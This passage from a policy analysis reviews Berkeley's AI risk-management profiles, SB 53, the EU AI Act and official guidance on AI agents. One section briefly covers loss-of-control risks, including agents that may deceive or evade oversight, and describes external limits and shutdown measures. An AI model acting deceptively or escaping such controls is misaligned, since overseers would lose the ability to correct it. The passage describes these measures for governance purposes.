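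Anthropic's current policy departs from the paper on one important point. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to the models already available. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so total risk can keep growing even when each step looks small. The 2026 policy lets Anthropic rely heavily on this comparison when it decides to go ahead, if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, explicitly approve. Anthropic must still report the absolute level of risk.

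### What California and the European Union require

Two binding regimes now cover the largest developers, which makes it possible to test the idea that soft law feeds into hard law.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most heavily to frontier developers (companies that train the most computationally demanding models) with annual revenues above $500 million. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet these criteria. Each must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Steptoe's *California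 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

The companies choose which standards to use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

The Berkeley profile probably doesn't count as a standard in the usual sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines international standards as documents developed by consensus and approved by recognized bodies. The initiative consulted widely on the profile, but no such body has approved it. The profile might qualify as an industry best practice if enough of the industry used it, but evidence of that use is missing. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to align their frameworks with standards such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC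 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization.

A developer could still give the profile some legal force by including it in its published compliance framework. The developer must implement what it publishes, so the attorney general could then hold it to the profile's steps. Compliance frameworks are therefore the best place to look for citations of Berkeley's work.

Academic work could also influence SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main ones, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that they should reflect "scientific literature" and widely accepted standards. Changing the definitions could affect which companies the law covers, but it would not require any of them to follow the profile.

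The European Union has stronger powers than those in SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk as well as disclose how they manage it. These rules come closer than SB 53 to what the Berkeley researchers asked for in 2023.

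The Act does not give the profile any special status either. A provider can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice, or through European harmonized standards once they exist. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. It could cite the profile in doing so, but the Commission would not have to accept it. Companies that sign the EU's code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, as METR (2025) points out. Research from Berkeley or elsewhere might help a company decide what is state of the art.

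The claim that voluntary practice could become law was right, but the companies' own practices had the clearest path into law. GovAI describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state legislation up to June 2026, finds that modest bills that mirror industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it formalized transparency practices that responsible developers already followed.

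Berkeley could have influenced SB 53 less directly, through the state working group on frontier models whose recommendations the bill was meant to implement. The group published its final report in June 2025. It is still unclear whether that report cites the initiative.

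## The profile for AI agents and the charge of delay, 2025 to 2026

While lawmakers in California and Europe were settling rules for large models, developers were turning those models into agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The general-purpose AI profile had little advice on agents. In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues left the subject to a later version because they did not "yet know enough about this technology in practice" to offer much that developers could act on. They noted that Microsoft's Autogen, a toolkit for building agents, had only reached version 0.4, and that Anthropic called Claude's ability to operate a computer experimental. They still considered the risks serious and advised developers to be very cautious.

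The initiative published a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote it, again following the four functions of the AI RMF. *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the advertising trade news site PPC Land, describes the profile at length. PPC Land often writes that the profile "mandates" a practice, but the guidance is voluntary, like the framework it extends.

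### What changes when the system is an agent

Most risk guidance focuses on assessing the model. According to PPC Land, Madkour and colleagues think much of this guidance still applies to agents but can miss risks from the rest of the system, such as the tools an agent can use and the other agents it works with. One agent might make up a fact and pass it to another, which then acts on it. Two agents that seem safe when tested separately can also cause harm together.

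They therefore recommend testing whole systems under realistic conditions. An evaluator would compare a group of agents with single agents doing parts of the same task and, where possible, with people doing similar work. The evaluator would also test how the agents perform when part of the system fails or a deadline is tight.

The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls the agent directly, to L5, where the user only observes. Oversight increases with the level, and L4 and L5 systems need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to specific roles. A scale suits agents better than a yes-or-no definition because the same model can draft an email for a person to approve in one product and send it unprompted in another.

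Besides model developers, the agentic profile gives work to the companies that sell and buy agents, and to the people who use them:

- Model developers build in defenses that make an agent's planning, reasoning and tool use safer.
- Vendors disclose the risks in an agent's workflow and carry out security assessments.
- Business buyers put agent-specific safeguards in their contracts and ask vendors to disclose the level of autonomy.
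- Users give clear objectives, read requests for approval before accepting them, and help to refine the oversight rules.

The buyers' role may be the most practical of these, because a large customer can pressure a vendor by refusing to sign a contract, and the initiative cannot. The users' role is harder to rely on, since people who approve many requests a day may stop reading them. Madkour and colleagues recommend watching for such over-reliance and decision fatigue.

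The profile recommends automatic alerts when an agent departs from expected behavior, malfunctions, nearly causes harm or is involved in a serious incident. Organizations would report incidents to the appropriate oversight bodies and add them to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Near misses are worth including because a new technology has few serious failures to learn from. But reporting is voluntary, so the public record would depend on companies disclosing problems with their own products.

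The longest part of the guidance on reducing risks covers loss of control, which NIST left out of the risk categories in its generative AI profile. Madkour and colleagues recommend treating an agent as untrusted if its developers cannot see enough of its reasoning. They want external limits on what such an agent can do, whether or not it has bad intentions, so that safety does not depend on its good behavior.

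The profile also acknowledges several limits. Organizations classify agents differently, which makes common recommendations harder to write. Methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, including deception and unexpected behavior among groups of agents, are immature. Agents can do too much, too quickly, for people to review it all. Detailed logs help but can become a form of surveillance, so the profile advises organizations to record only what they need and to limit how long they keep it.

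Managing agents also costs more than managing general-purpose models, and the authors expect competition to lead some companies to underinvest. This is the same enforcement problem, and it gets worse when guidance costs more to follow.

### Reception outside government

The initiative launched the profile at an online event on 11 February. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* lists panelists from GovAI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum. People working on agent governance were therefore willing to discuss the profile, though speaking at the launch does not mean they endorsed it.

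Commentators noticed the profile quickly. On 22 February, *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026*, by the HackerNoon contributor giovannicoletta (2026), discussed it alongside a framework from Singapore and several from industry. Coverage like this and PPC Land's can bring the profile to companies that do not follow AI policy, though neither article is evidence that a company used it.

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of AI agents, but says it describes the risks more specifically than the safeguards. The commentary offers its author's own list of 48 controls as the remedy.

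The criticism is partly right. It is weakest where it suggests that the profile's human oversight only reviews what an agent has already done. According to PPC Land, Madkour and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's plan before it acts, having a person approve any communication outside the organization, and requiring human review of high-risk or unusual actions.

The complaint about specificity is more convincing. The profile names many kinds of safeguard, but organizations must decide for themselves which actions are high-risk and how severe a problem must be to justify a partial or complete shutdown. The general-purpose AI profile has the same weakness in its guidance on "substantial" risk. A rival catalogue might well be more precise, but the commentary contains no test showing that the catalogue's controls work better, and its author has an obvious interest in the comparison.

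The best sign of interest from researchers is *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July. It names the "CLTC risk profile" and MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, as emerging frameworks that examine how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome. A citation in guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, would be a better sign of industry interest, but it is unclear whether one exists. The agenda also lists projects that could make a risk-management framework for agents work in practice, so it does not appear to treat the Berkeley profile as sufficient.

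Mentions by companies that sell compliance services deserve much less weight. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, for example, uses the profile to argue that most organizations have a significant gap in how they measure the risks of agents. Such a company benefits when its customers believe they have this gap.

### Official guidance on agents

The profile has no confirmed citation in three official efforts that could cite it: guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, Singapore's framework for agents, and new work at NIST.

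The clearest result is that the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) does not mention Berkeley. Its co-authors include two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the cybersecurity centers of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It came out on 30 April, more than two months after the Berkeley launch (NSA, 2026). Its list of further resources includes the AI RMF and catalogues of security threats from the nonprofits OWASP and MITRE.

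Much of the advice overlaps with Berkeley's. The agencies recommend giving agents the fewest privileges they need, keeping logs, requiring human approval for high-impact actions and increasing autonomy in stages. These are mostly established security practices, so the overlap is weak evidence that the agencies borrowed from Berkeley. The agencies are stricter on one basic point, saying that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want organizations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, which may help explain why they cited security catalogues and not a dedicated AI profile.

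Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. IMDA credits the framework's scale of human involvement to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At the most autonomous end of that scale, the agent operates and the human observes, much as at Berkeley's L5. IMDA probably did not take the idea from Berkeley, since it credits Knight. The other notes in the framework's introduction do not cite Berkeley either, but the later chapters or the annex of further resources may.

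IMDA revised Singapore's framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies from, among others, the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday. Berkeley's profiles lack such case studies. These are better evidence of practical use than the initiative's retrospective tests, although case studies can be flattering and some may describe what a company was already doing.

NIST had barely started its own work on agents. It announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in mid-February, within days of the Berkeley launch, and CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026) described it as a listening exercise. In March, outside groups were still sending comments on agent security to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the think tank FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) shows. Guidance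 from this work would be the natural place for NIST to cite the profile. It is unclear whether the Berkeley group sent comments this time, as it did at every stage of the AI RMF, or whether any later NIST document on agents refers to its work.

### How late was the guidance?

The charge of delay is easier to test than most claims about the initiative, because it depends largely on dates.

| Date | Berkeley | Others |
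|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | | NIST publishes the AI RMF |
| November 2023 | General-purpose AI profile, version 1.0 | |
| July 2024 | | NIST publishes its generative AI profile |
| January 2025 | Version 1.1, with agents left for later | |
| November 2025 | | Google Cloud publishes guidelines for agents |
| February 2026 | Agentic profile | NIST announces its agent initiative |
| April 2026 | | Cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on agents |
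| May 2026 | | Singapore publishes version 1.5 of its framework |

Version 1.1 was already slightly dated when it came out, since its examples of frontier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from August 2024. The revocation of President Biden's executive order in January 2025 did limited damage to the profile. The order had supplied reporting duties, a definition of dual-use models and a threshold for the computing power used in training, but a developer could carry out all nine of the profile's minimum steps without it.

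The wait for guidance on agents matters more. The agentic profile came 13 months after version 1.1, and businesses did not wait for it. PPC Land reports that the marketing company LiveRamp gave agents access to a network of 900 partners in October 2025, and that Amazon opened its advertising tools to agents in January 2026. Companies like these had to make their first decisions about permissions and oversight without Berkeley's help.

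Some of this delay comes from how the initiative works. Barrett and colleagues include a subject only when they can give advice that is clear enough to use and unlikely to do harm if someone misapplies it. They also draw on what leading companies already do. Both practices help keep speculation out of the guidance, but they mean it will usually lag behind the technology.

The initiative has also fallen behind on the general-purpose AI profile, which it hoped to update every year. A web search found no successor to version 1.1 by December 2026, 23 months after its release. Work on the agentic profile may be part of the reason, since five of its six authors had also worked on version 1.1.

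Berkeley published its general-purpose AI profile eight months before NIST's generative AI profile, and it had finished guidance on agents when NIST was starting to ask for views. NIST is an easy comparison, though, because a federal agency has to consult widely before it publishes. Singapore is a more demanding one. Its framework was already in circulation in February 2026, and by May IMDA had published a substantial revision that incorporated companies' feedback.

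NIST has been slow to update the AI RMF for agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a March paper on agents and the law, notes that the framework has no separate definition of agentic AI and covers agents under its general definition of an AI system. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not help companies manage agents. It is unclear whether NIST has completed the revision. If NIST renumbers the framework's outcomes, the initiative will have to rearrange both of its profiles to match.

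Defenders of the profiles can reply that procedures go out of date more slowly than lists of models and tests. Barrett and colleagues wanted version 1.1, like their 2022 paper, to remain usable for ten years. Their suggestion to limit an AI system's access to the minimum it needs has lasted well so far, and both the agentic profile and the cybersecurity agencies recommended the same for agents in 2026. Their more specific suggestion that developers consider keeping a learning model away from web forms has aged less well, now that companies sell agents that can click and type on almost any website.

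The reply works better for general-purpose models than for agents. A developer can still use version 1.1 to identify misuses, set thresholds and decide whether to proceed, even if every model named in it is obsolete. For agents, the procedures needed updating as well as the examples. Madkour and colleagues added levels of autonomy, duties for buyers and tests of agents working together because they thought an assessment of the model alone could miss important risks. A company that deployed agents in 2025 could not have got these from the older profile, even with a newer list of examples.
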